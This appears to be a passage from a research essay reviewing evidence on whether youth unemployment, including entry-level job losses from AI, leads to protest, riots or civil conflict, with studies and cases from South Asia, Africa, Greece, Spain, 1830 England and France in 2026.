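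Whether graduates without suitable jobs revolt depends more on whom they blame than on how angry they are. In Goldstone's cases, the state controlled access to good careers, so frustrated graduates turned against it. In the countries where AI has spread fastest, private firms make most entry-level hiring decisions. Graduates who blame those firms can demand taxes, regulation or hiring rules from a government they still accept. They would have reason to oppose the government itself if they decided that it was protecting the firms or that no election would change its policy. They may also blame AI for job losses caused by a general hiring slowdown.

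## Protest and riots in countries that are still young

If graduates without suitable work are more likely to protest than to join an insurgency, the effect should be easiest to find where there are many young people and protest is common. Urdal's comparison of countries linked youth bulges to both riots and armed conflict. Researchers who looked below the national level, at cities, states and individuals, have had more trouble finding that link.

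### Unrest in 55 cities

Urdal and Hoelscher (2009), in *Urban Youth Bulges and Social Disorder*, collected data on unrest in 55 major cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 2006, from strikes and peaceful demonstrations to riots, terrorism and armed conflict. They used United Nations estimates of each country's urban population to test whether cities had more unrest where men aged 15 to 24 made up a larger share of that population. In general they did not, for either violent or peaceful unrest.

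They also tested whether a large male cohort increased the risk of unrest where young people were shut out of opportunities, measured indirectly by informal employment, economic growth, education and the balance between the sexes. They found that it did not, but slow growth, little secondary schooling and a lack of democratic institutions were each associated with more unrest. Urdal and Hoelscher (2012), in *Explaining Urban Social Disorder and Violence*, extended the data to 2009 and again found more unrest where growth was low. Unrest was most likely in hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, while youth bulges and economic inequality made no difference.

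The youth-bulge theory combines economic stagnation with a large youth population, but in these results a stagnant economy seems to lead to protest whether or not young people are unusually numerous. This is some reason to think that a shortage of jobs could cause unrest in a country with an ordinary age structure, though it is in some tension with Gerling's finding that unemployment is more dangerous where the youth cohort is large. Low growth is also only a rough measure of missing jobs. If AI removed entry-level jobs while output kept rising, neither study would have counted that as a bad year.

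### Riots in Indian states

Urdal's *Population, Resources and Political Violence* found that armed conflict was more common in Indian states with younger populations. It also counted 793 violent political events in 27 states from 1956 to 2002, most of which killed at least one person, and these too were more frequent where the youth share was higher.

The other was riots between Hindus and Muslims. A youth bulge mattered for these only in states where urban incomes were very unequal. Urban inequality was also independently associated with more riots, while urban poverty was associated with fewer. This pattern fits relative deprivation better than the idea that the poor riot because they have little to lose. Rapid urban growth did not make young people more dangerous on any of the three measures, though many writers expect it to.

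This is limited support for a link between youth and rioting. Urdal concluded that population variables in general mattered little for these riots, which other scholars attribute to party politics. The age data came from censuses held once a decade. Urdal noted that unemployment in India was especially high among educated young people but did not include unemployment in the models, so the results cannot show whether the young rioters lacked work.

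### What African surveys show

The Afrobarometer survey asks people across Africa the same questions, including whether they have voted or joined a protest. Africa Briefing's *Africa's youth vote less, protest more* reports that in 39 countries between 2021 and 2023, people aged 18 to 35 were 18 percentage points less likely than older people to say they had voted, and more likely to say they had protested.

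Young people may behave differently because they are young (an age effect), because of what was happening in the year of the survey (a period effect), or because their generation grew up in particular circumstances (a cohort effect). These effects are hard to separate, since a person's age is the survey year minus the year of birth. Kumove and Dyrstad (2025), in *Do Youth Bulges Affect Voting and Protesting?*, used a statistical model that estimates a curve for age while treating birth cohorts and survey years as groups with their own typical behaviour.

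In *Youth bulges and political participation in sub-Saharan Africa*, Kumove, Dyrstad and Sakor (2025) report on voting and protest in 39 countries between 1999 and 2021. Voting rises with age and later falls, and later-born generations vote less. Protest declines with age, with no clear difference between generations. When they simulated populations with more young people, turnout fell and protest rose.

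Since generations hardly differ in how much they protest, the predicted rise must come mostly from the change in the mix of ages. Suppose 14% of adults under 30 protest in a given year, and 10% of older adults. If those under 30 grow from 40% to 50% of adults, the share of all adults who protest rises from 11.6% to 12%, even though neither group has become more likely to protest. AI would not reproduce this effect, because a hiring freeze doesn't change the number of young people.

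Other researchers have reached different conclusions from the same surveys. Nkansah (2025), in *The “Demo-conomics” in African Youth Politics*, also found that young people in countries with a larger youth bulge protested more, voted less and were more willing to use force for a political cause. But unemployed members of a large cohort were less likely to protest than employed ones, perhaps because protest takes money, contacts and confidence that the unemployed lack. In countries with high youth unemployment, support for democracy was weaker and approval of military rule was higher. If these findings are right, counting protests may be a poor way to detect the political damage from lost jobs.

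Nkansah and Hackenesch, in *African youth and the future of democracy*, studied 40 countries between 2016 and 2023 and found that larger youth cohorts were associated with more voting but had no direct effect on protest. Social media use was a better predictor, with users voting less and protesting more.

Dorward and Hoelscher, in *Urbanisation and the political demography of African cities*, matched survey answers to the age structure of the city where each person lived. People in cities with a larger share of young adults were no more or less likely to vote, but their odds of having protested in the past year were 16% to 22% lower for each step up the youth-share scale. The abstract reports no significant relationship with protest, but the results show a clear negative one. The odds fell for every age group and most among older residents, so the gap between young and old was widest in the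 youngest cities.

| | Years or survey rounds | Voting where there are more young people | Protest where there are more young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumove and Dyrstad | 1999–2021 | Lower | Higher |
| Nkansah | Rounds 2–8 | Lower | Higher |
| Nkansah and Hackenesch | 2016–2023 | Higher | No direct effect |
| Dorward and Hoelscher (cities) | 2011–2020 | No difference | Lower |

Because studies based on the same survey project reach such different results, a large youth cohort probably has only a small effect on protest, and the estimate probably depends on the years and model chosen. Personal circumstances seem to matter more. Dorward and Hoelscher found that better-educated people and those who had recently gone without food, medicine or other essentials were much more likely to have protested. Having a paid job lowered the odds by only about 9%, at the edge of statistical significance.

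### Why cities and countries give different answers

Dorward and Hoelscher suggest migration as one explanation for their result. A city may be young because its jobs attract young people, so a high youth share can be a sign of opportunity. A whole country is young mainly because its birth rate has been high, which usually goes with poverty. Dorward and Hoelscher also suggest that politicians in young cities have more reason to court young voters, who then have less to protest about.

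Another problem with comparing cities is that many protests are aimed at the national government. People travel to the capital, or march in every large town on the same day, over a tax or a ban that affects the entire country. If a national youth bulge made such protests more likely, a comparison of cities would detect it only if the younger cities had more of them. Urdal and Hoelscher's study avoids this problem because its age data describe each country's whole urban population. But all 55 of its cities were in regions that were young for most of the period, and few resembled an ageing European city. The study therefore provides little evidence about the difference between a youth share of 15% and one of 35%.

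The city studies are therefore good evidence that a concentration of young people does not make a place disorderly, but weaker evidence against a national effect. Still, anyone who applies a national effect to AI has to explain how it works if it does not show up in the local job markets where young people look for work.

### Three youth-led movements

Since 2024, young people have led large protests in many countries. DW's *Why the youth jobs crisis is becoming global* (2026) connects weak job prospects with protests in Kenya, Peru, Nepal, Indonesia, the Philippines, South Africa, Morocco and India. Bangladesh, Nepal and India are useful to compare because they are neighbours with fairly similar age structures. People aged 15 to 24 are roughly a quarter of adults in each, compared with the 15% typical of rich countries and the 35% at which Urdal's estimates show a much higher risk of war.

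The Bangladeshi movement of 2024 was the one most directly about jobs. That June, a court restored a rule reserving 30% of government posts for descendants of veterans of the 1971 war of independence. Students demanded open competition. Government posts are valuable because educated people struggle to find other work. *Graduating into Uncertainty* (Jacques, 2026) reports that about 36% of the most highly educated young Bangladeshis are jobless. In July the Supreme Court cut all reserved posts to 7%, which gave the students most of what they had asked for. By then, however, security forces had killed large numbers of protesters, and the movement was demanding that Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resign. She fled the country on 5 August. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died.

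In early September 2025 Nepal's government triggered protests by blocking 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, for failing to register with it. Young Nepalis had been using them to share pictures of politicians' children living in luxury, and the protesters demanded an end to corruption as well as to the ban. On 8 September police shot dead 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, but the next day crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. More than 70 people died in all, and a former chief justice took over as interim prime minister until elections. The trigger had nothing to do with work, but GZERO Media's *The kids are not alright* puts youth unemployment at over 20% and calls it a factor in the protests.

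India's Cockroach Janta Party (*janta* means "people's") began as a satirical online project and drew millions of followers after a remark by the chief justice. Only hundreds came to its first street protest, in Delhi on 6 June 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Mock political party for India's young 'cockroaches' holds first street protest* (2026). Dasgupta's *India youth-led protest movement plans to expand nationally* (2026) describes a demand that the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resign for failing to stop leaks of examination papers, amid student suicides. Two weeks later supporters were banging steel plates with spoons, and on 20 July they scuffled with police while trying to march to Parliament. Pradhan resigned on 25 July after 50 days of protest, according to Bajpai's *Cockroach Protests* (2026).

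Unemployment among Indians aged 15 to 29 was about 10% in the official survey for 2023–24, and much higher among graduates. Khandekar and Kuchay (2026), in *India's Gen Z 'Cockroach People's Party' started as satire but is serious*, describe a movement against corruption at a time when young people had too few opportunities.

### Jobs as one complaint among several

Joblessness cannot explain when these protests happened. Youth unemployment in Nepal had been high for years before September 2025 and did not jump in the week the government blocked Facebook. High youth unemployment also does not reliably lead to revolt. GZERO Media gives China's official youth unemployment rate for August 2025 as 18.9%, close to Nepal's, and China had no comparable uprising.

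Erica Chenoweth and Matthew Cebul reviewed these movements and found that many took place in countries with weak economies, high unemployment and large youth populations, according to a Harvard Kennedy School summary. Many of the protests were less about democracy than about socioeconomic issues, inequality, corruption and nepotism. In the three South Asian cases, the protesters objected less to the shortage of good positions than to how officials handed them out: by ancestry in Bangladesh, to the children of the powerful in Nepal, and to people who had bought the exam paper in India. A shortage makes such unfairness matter more, because far fewer people would care who got into the civil service if there were plenty of good private jobs.

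This resembles the pattern Goldstone found before older revolutions, where the state controlled access to good careers and the people it shut out turned against it. It also suggests that AI could lead to unrest indirectly, even if protesters never mention it. If AI leads private firms to hire fewer graduates, more graduates will take exams for government jobs, and each leaked exam paper or reserved job will anger more people.

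How far a protest goes also depends on the government's response. In Bangladesh and Nepal, the authorities conceded the original demand only after killing protesters, and by then the protesters were demanding more. Chenoweth and Cebul report that youth protests are no more likely than others to use violence but face harsher repression. They also cite research finding that campaigns with extensive youth participation are more than twice as likely to succeed. Success may not bring jobs, though, since another study found no link between youth protest and lower youth unemployment afterwards.

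There is little sign that AI caused the joblessness behind these movements. GZERO Media calls AI the top reason young people cannot find work, but its evidence is a count of British job advertisements and a survey of managers in seven large economies, none in South Asia or Africa. Sara Elder, a youth employment specialist at the International Labour Organization (ILO) interviewed by DW, thinks AI is one current cause but that others matter more, mainly that economies create too few jobs for the number of young people looking.

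### AI in countries with many young graduates

Entry-level job losses from AI could coincide with a large young population in countries such as India, the Philippines, Bangladesh and Kenya. Many graduates there hope for office work, and foreign companies pay local firms to answer calls, process documents and write software. Jacques reports that 1.2 billion people will enter the job markets of developing economies over the next decade, and that youth unemployment in Asia is often highest among the best educated. In Thailand, 3.9% of people aged 15 to 24 were unemployed last year, compared with 13.2% of those who had studied beyond secondary school.

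The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) gives the best regional estimate of exposure, covering the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Nearly 80 million workers, 22.9% of the total, are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed occupations. The figures measure what is technically feasible, and there was no evidence of large-scale job losses when the study came out in July, according to Bernama's *AI May Affect Nearly 80 Million Workers In The ASEAN Region* (2026). The ILO expects women and new entrants to the workforce to feel the effects most.

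The Philippines is the most exposed country in the region. BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026) gives the ILO's figure as 27.2% of workers, or about 12.7 million people, against 21% to 22% in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. If young Filipinos' jobs were exposed at the same rate, AI removed half of the exposed jobs, and nobody who lost one found another, young people would lose 13.6% of their jobs. That is equivalent to cohort growth of 16%, or about three points of youth share. At Ibrahim's estimate of 2% per point, the odds of a riot would rise by about 6%. If AI removed only the most exposed jobs, and these were 3.3% of the total as across the region, the equivalent cohort growth would be 3%.

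Those averages don't show how concentrated the losses would be. Outsourcing firms employ well over 1.5 million Filipinos, many of them young graduates, and most of the offices are in Manila and a few other cities. Protest is easier to organise there than in the villages where most unexposed workers live.

Evidence on actual hiring in these countries is much thinner than in the United States, where payroll records track young workers month by month, and it does not yet show the pattern seen there. Elder told DW that young people's jobs in science, engineering, health and information technology had kept growing in most countries, while opportunities had declined in manufacturing, construction and services. Youth unemployment rose in eight of the ILO's 11 world regions between 2023 and 2025, including Southeast Asia. Since AI has so far affected factories and building sites least, the rise looks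 more like a general shortage of jobs than a result of AI.

### How far the theory's conditions hold

Young countries with large outsourcing industries meet more of the conditions for violence than rich ones do. They have more young people, and in many of them unemployment among the educated was high before AI arrived. Few young people there can claim unemployment benefit if they never find a first job. Some of these countries have armed groups that are already recruiting. Urdal counted five active armed conflicts inside India in 2005, and the Philippines has fought communist and Islamist insurgents for decades. In the recruitment model, joining such a group is a realistic alternative for a jobless graduate in these countries, unlike in Denmark.

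Countries with young populations would also gain less from the technology that took the jobs. When an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with software, the saving goes to the bank, its customers and its shareholders, most of whom live outside the Philippines. The Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, and its government has no new profit to tax instead. The government would have to pay for any help to displaced workers out of a smaller economy.

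However, Urdal and Malmberg found a higher risk of armed conflict only where the number of children was still growing quickly. That condition mostly no longer holds in India, Bangladesh and the Philippines, where women now have about two children each. Kenya, where women have more than three children each and young people are about a third of adults, is closer to the countries where the risk was higher. Young Kenyans have already protested over something other than work. In June 2024 they forced the president to withdraw a bill that would have raised taxes, after police had killed dozens of them.

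## Youth unemployment and unrest in rich, ageing countries

Rich countries with small young populations are a closer precedent for AI job losses than countries with youth bulges, and some have already had severe shortages of first jobs. The most extreme recent cases are Greece and Spain after the 2008 financial crisis, when more than half of the young people in the labour force were out of work. Protests and some riots followed, many voters abandoned the established parties, and hundreds of thousands of people emigrated, but neither country had an armed conflict.

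### Greece and Spain after 2008

Youth unemployment in Greece and Spain passed 50% in 2012 and peaked in 2013. That rate leaves out students who are not looking for work, so the share of all 15- to 24-year-olds with a job is a better measure of job losses. That share halved in Greece and fell by slightly more in Spain.

| | Greece | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Youth unemployment rate, 2007 | 23% | 18% |
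| Youth unemployment rate, 2013 | 58% | 56% |
| Young people with a job, 2008 | 24% | 36% |
| Young people with a job, 2013 | 12% | 17% |
| Equivalent cohort growth | 100% | 110% |

The shock in both countries was far larger than the loss of half of young people's jobs in AI-exposed occupations, which would be equivalent to 40% growth in the youth cohort. People aged 15 to 24 were only about 12% of adults in both countries in 2013.

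Greece had the more violent protests. They began before unemployment had risen much, when a police officer shot dead 15-year-old Alexandros Grigoropoulos in Athens on 6 December 2008 and young people rioted across the country for weeks. On 5 May 2010, during a general strike against budget cuts, arsonists firebombed an Athens bank, killing three employees. On 12 February 2012, as parliament approved further cuts, rioters set fire to dozens of buildings in the city. In September 2013 a supporter of the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn killed the rapper Pavlos Fyssas, and gunmen shot dead two of the party's members six weeks later.

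In Spain, tens of thousands of people marched on 15 May 2011, and many then camped in city squares for weeks. One of the groups behind the march, Youth Without a Future, counted the lack of work among its main complaints. The movement was overwhelmingly peaceful.

In both countries, the anger changed election results. In Greece, Golden Dawn rose from 0.3% of the vote in 2009 to 7% in 2012. The left-wing party Syriza rose from about 5% in 2009 to 36% in January 2015 and formed a government. In Spain, the left-wing party Podemos won 21% in December 2015, less than two years after it was founded. More than 400,000 people also emigrated from Greece between 2008 and 2013, and more people left Spain than arrived between 2010 and 2014, though most of those leaving were foreign nationals.

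Neither Greece nor Spain came near the threshold of 25 battle deaths in a year, even though both had armed groups that people could have joined. In Greece, the Sect of Revolutionaries, a tiny left-wing group, killed a police officer in 2009 and a journalist in 2010 but never grew into an insurgency. In Spain, the Basque separatist group ETA announced the end of its armed campaign in October 2011, when nearly half of the young workforce was unemployed. If unemployment alone made recruiting easy, both groups should have been growing.

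Greece and Spain are a small sample for an event as rare as civil conflict. If the chance of a new conflict were 1% a year, two countries with enough jobs would both avoid one for ten years 82% of the time. Urdal's estimate implies that doubling a cohort that makes up 12% of adults would raise the risk by about half, which would lower that figure to 74%. The peace in Greece and Spain is consistent with either level of risk. It does count against the idea that mass youth unemployment by itself makes civil war likely in a rich country, because two countries that each faced a 50% chance over the decade would both avoid war only a quarter of the time.

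### Spending cuts and unrest

Greeks and Spaniards were protesting about budget cuts as well as jobs, and a researcher cannot separate the two effects by studying a single country. Ponticelli and Voth's *Austerity and anarchy* compares 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008, using counts of the riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in the New York Times.

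On average, a country had fewer than 1.4 incidents a year when government spending was rising as a share of GDP. It had 2.7 when spending fell by more than 3% of GDP, and about four when spending fell by 5% or more. Moderate cuts made no difference, and tax rises had little effect. Most of the extra incidents were riots, demonstrations and strikes. Attempted revolutions, which include armed rebellions, were rare throughout, at about one per country every 18 years.

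For the years after 1970, Ponticelli and Voth also controlled for changes in unemployment. Spending cuts remained linked to unrest, but rising unemployment had no clear effect. The margin of error is wide enough that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment could have as large an effect as a spending cut of 1% of GDP. The unemployment measure also covers workers of all ages.

A recession could cause both budget cuts and unrest. Because governments tend to copy their neighbours, Ponticelli and Voth looked only at the part of each country's cuts that its neighbours' earlier decisions predicted. The link between cuts and unrest remained, but it was about ten times as large as in the simple comparison. They suggest that governments avoid cuts when they fear unrest, which would make the simple comparison understate the effect. This is reasonable, but it can't easily explain a tenfold gap, so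 the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The link appeared only in full democracies, a group that includes most of the rich countries where AI is spreading fastest. Elsewhere the estimate was close to zero but very imprecise. If these results carry over, a hiring freeze by private firms is less likely to lead to protests than government cuts to schools or pensions. AI could still lead to such cuts if it reduced tax revenue.

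### Voting and extremist crime

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) examines how politics changed after banking crises, using 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. The far right gained most, with its average vote share rising from about 6% in the five years before a crisis to about 10% in the five years after. Allowing for economic growth and inflation reduced the gain to about 30% of the earlier share, which would take a party from 6% to about 8%. The far left had no comparable gain on average, so Greece and Spain, where the biggest winners were on the left, were exceptions.

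Governing also became harder. In Spain, the two main parties' combined vote share fell from 83.8% in 2008 to 73.4% in 2011. Across all 20 countries, the number of strikes, riots and demonstrations rose from about 1.2 a year before a crisis to just under three after it. Since the Second World War, however, violent riots have not risen significantly after crises, and most of the political effects have faded within ten years. Golden Dawn roughly followed this pattern and lost all its seats in 2019.

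Funke and colleagues found nothing similar after ordinary recessions, or even after very deep ones without a banking crisis. Unemployment usually rises in deep recessions, so this is a reason to doubt that job losses alone push voters to extremes. Banking crises may be different because voters can blame bankers and the governments that rescue them. AI job losses could also give voters someone to blame, since they can see which companies profit.

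There is better evidence that unemployment affects extremist crime. *Unemployment and Right-wing Extremist Crime*, by Zweimüller, Falk and Kuhn, compared German states and found more right-wing crime where and when unemployment was high. Unemployment accounted for most of the difference between eastern and western Germany, which many had attributed to the east's communist past. The link was much stronger for non-violent offences than for violent ones. Although young people commit a large share of these crimes, the effect of youth unemployment did not differ from that of unemployment in general. Job losses can therefore increase extremist crime in a country with few young people, but the increase is mostly in non-violent offences.

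Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that voters in western European regions more exposed to industrial robots moved towards nationalist and radical-right parties. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in American labour markets with more robots. But robots mainly displaced factory workers, many of them middle-aged and without degrees. Young graduates who lose office work to AI may vote differently, as young Greeks and Spaniards did.

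### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

In 1830, English farm labourers, hardly any of whom could vote, attacked the machines that were taking their work. Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do as much as five could by hand. The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. They were named after "Captain Swing", the made-up name signed on the rioters' threatening letters.

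*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with the machines and 13.6% in parishes without them.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay because the land was hard to work. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots from 1830 to 1832. Clay had not affected unrest before 1830, so the machines probably explain the difference in riots.

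The size of the effect is much less certain. In the simple comparison, one extra machine was associated with about 0.4 more riots, but the soil method gives an estimate of more than six. The records miss most of the machines, which probably explains part of the difference. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertised one.

Winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, a small difference that would not normally double the number of riots. Labourers who still had work may have earned less or expected to lose their jobs next, and the machines were nearby targets. The official unemployment rate may therefore be a poor guide to how people react to a new technology.

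In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, where labourers had other jobs nearby, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was also weaker where labourers could still graze animals on common land. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive, because the soil method does not work well on parts of the data. For young people whom AI shuts out of office work, jobs in occupations less exposed to AI play the same role as jobs in the manufacturing towns did.

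The army put down the riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, but only 19 people were executed. The rioters mostly wanted higher wages and the machines gone, and did not try to overthrow the government. England in 1830 was poor and young by today's standards, with roughly four in ten people under 15, but even there job losses to machines led to riots, not civil war.

### What kept the unrest below civil war

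A fairly prosperous European country with mass unemployment can have a civil war, as Austria did in 1934. About a quarter of its workers were unemployed in 1933. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss suspended parliament that March, and both main political camps had private armies. The following February, the socialist militia fought the army, the police and a right-wing militia for several days, and several hundred people died. Greece in 2013 still had elections, and none of its parties had a force that could fight the army.

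Fearon and Laitin estimated in 2003 that a country poorer than 90% of others had an 18% chance of a civil war starting within ten years, compared with 11% for a country with a median income and 1% for one richer than 90% of others. They think income matters mainly because richer countries tend to have stronger states, whose police, roads and administration make it hard for rebels to hide. Collier would say it matters because well-paid people are expensive to recruit as rebels.

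AI could raise a country's income while young people earn less, and the two explanations predict different results. If Fearon and Laitin are right, such a country would stay safe. If Collier is right, the rise in average income would hide a growing number of young people whom rebels could recruit cheaply. Greece fits Fearon and Laitin's explanation better, because its young people had very little to lose but its police and army kept working.

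The Greek state kept working partly because other European governments and the International Monetary Fund lent it about €290 billion. If AI cut tax revenue in most rich countries at once, there might be nobody to lend to them. Entry-level job losses alone would be too small to cause such a crisis. Personal income taxes and social security contributions make up about half of tax revenue in the average rich country, or roughly 17% of GDP. If AI removed half of young people's jobs in exposed occupations, less than 3% of the wage bill would disappear, and the government would lose revenue worth at most 0.5% of GDP. Ponticelli and Voth found no extra unrest after spending cuts of that size.

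A government would have to lose about 30% of its revenue from work before it was forced to cut spending by 5% of GDP, the level linked to the most unrest. That would mean AI replacing experienced workers on a large scale while the government failed to tax the resulting profits. The government would then be cutting services just as many more people needed them.

**Elections.** Syriza in Greece and Podemos in Spain gave angry voters new parties to support. In 2015, events in Greece came close to a test of what happens when voting changes nothing. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the lenders' terms for a new loan, and eight days later the government agreed to terms at least as harsh. There was no uprising, and Syriza won another election that September, although turnout fell by about seven percentage points. This suggests that disappointed voters are more likely to stay at home than to take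 up arms, at least while they can still remove a government. AI would do more damage here if it helped a government avoid elections than if voters merely disliked the government's economic policy.

Unemployment benefit probably did little to keep young Greeks peaceful, because it lasted a year at most and depended on past work, and Greece had no nationwide minimum income scheme until 2017. Families mattered more. Most Greeks and Spaniards under 25 lived with their parents, and in many households a parent's wage or a grandparent's pension supported several people. This protection would hold if AI affected only beginners, but it would weaken if parents lost their jobs too or if governments cut pensions to make up for lost taxes. Countries where young people usually live away from home would depend more on benefits.

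**Emigration.** Many of the Greeks who left went to Germany or Britain, where firms were still hiring. The evidence from 1830 suggests that this kind of escape matters a great deal. AI could remove that option if firms in the likely destinations also stopped hiring beginners.

**Age.** The median age in both Greece and Spain was above 40, and Cincotta found that new conflicts over the central government rarely start in peaceful countries where the median age is above 30. AI cannot make a population younger, so age is the one condition it would not change. It is uncertain how much protection age itself gives, because countries with older populations also tend to be rich and have strong governments, and nobody has observed such a country after it lost both its wealth and its strong government.

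### Protests in autumn 2026

Young people protested in several European countries in autumn 2026, but news reports do not list AI among their demands. The largest movement was in France, where high-school students began blocking their schools in September. When universities joined on 1 October, the protesters wanted replacements for absent teachers and more resources, according to Blick's *Les facs rejoignent la fronde des lycéens français* (2026). Euronews' *French school protests spread as fires, blockades deepen unrest* (2026) reports that some protests had become violent, with students starting fires.

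By early November the school protests had fuelled a wider movement against rising prices and poor public services. Euronews' *Students block high schools across France ahead of general strike* (2026) reports that the movement had drawn hundreds of thousands of people onto the streets over three weekends. On 10 November, students were still blocking dozens of schools and asking for better learning conditions, according to CNA's *French students block dozens of schools* (2026).

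Commentators have linked the movement to jobs. Bouchardon (2026), in *France's students in revolt*, mentions rising unemployment as background to the anger, along with zero growth, fuel prices and a new austerity budget. But the students who started the movement were roughly 15 to 18, so most were not yet looking for work. Their complaints about teachers and school buildings fit Ponticelli and Voth's finding about public spending much better than they fit a theory about entry-level jobs.

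In November, young people in seven countries, including France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, marched with placards reading "fight for our future". Mehta (2026), in *Europe's youth job crisis risks creating a talent-pipeline problem*, attributes the marches to living costs, falling education standards and a sense that older generations have had a better deal. Mehta describes youth unemployment as a further difficulty, and lists AI, slow growth and a weak labour market among the reasons for the decline in entry-level jobs.

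Junior hiring in Europe has fallen. Mehta cites research by the business school HEC Paris, which found that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 in France fell by 28% between 2022 and 2026. But Golo Henseke, an economist at University College London interviewed by DW, sees no broad youth jobs crisis in Europe. Since 2022, the share of young people who are not in work, education or training has risen in only a handful of countries, including Germany and Austria. It has fallen in much of southern Europe, and the countries that struggled most after the financial crisis have improved the most. Henseke has found that young people's employment grew more slowly where firms adopted AI faster, but that the effect is still small compared with that of the ordinary business cycle.

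So far, the clearest protests against AI in rich countries have come from people who already had jobs. More than 11,000 American film and television writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly to demand limits on AI, and won some of those limits. About 45,000 American dockworkers stopped work for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. Young people who have never had a job cannot strike, because they have no employer and usually no union. People in that position occupied city squares in Spain in 2011 instead.
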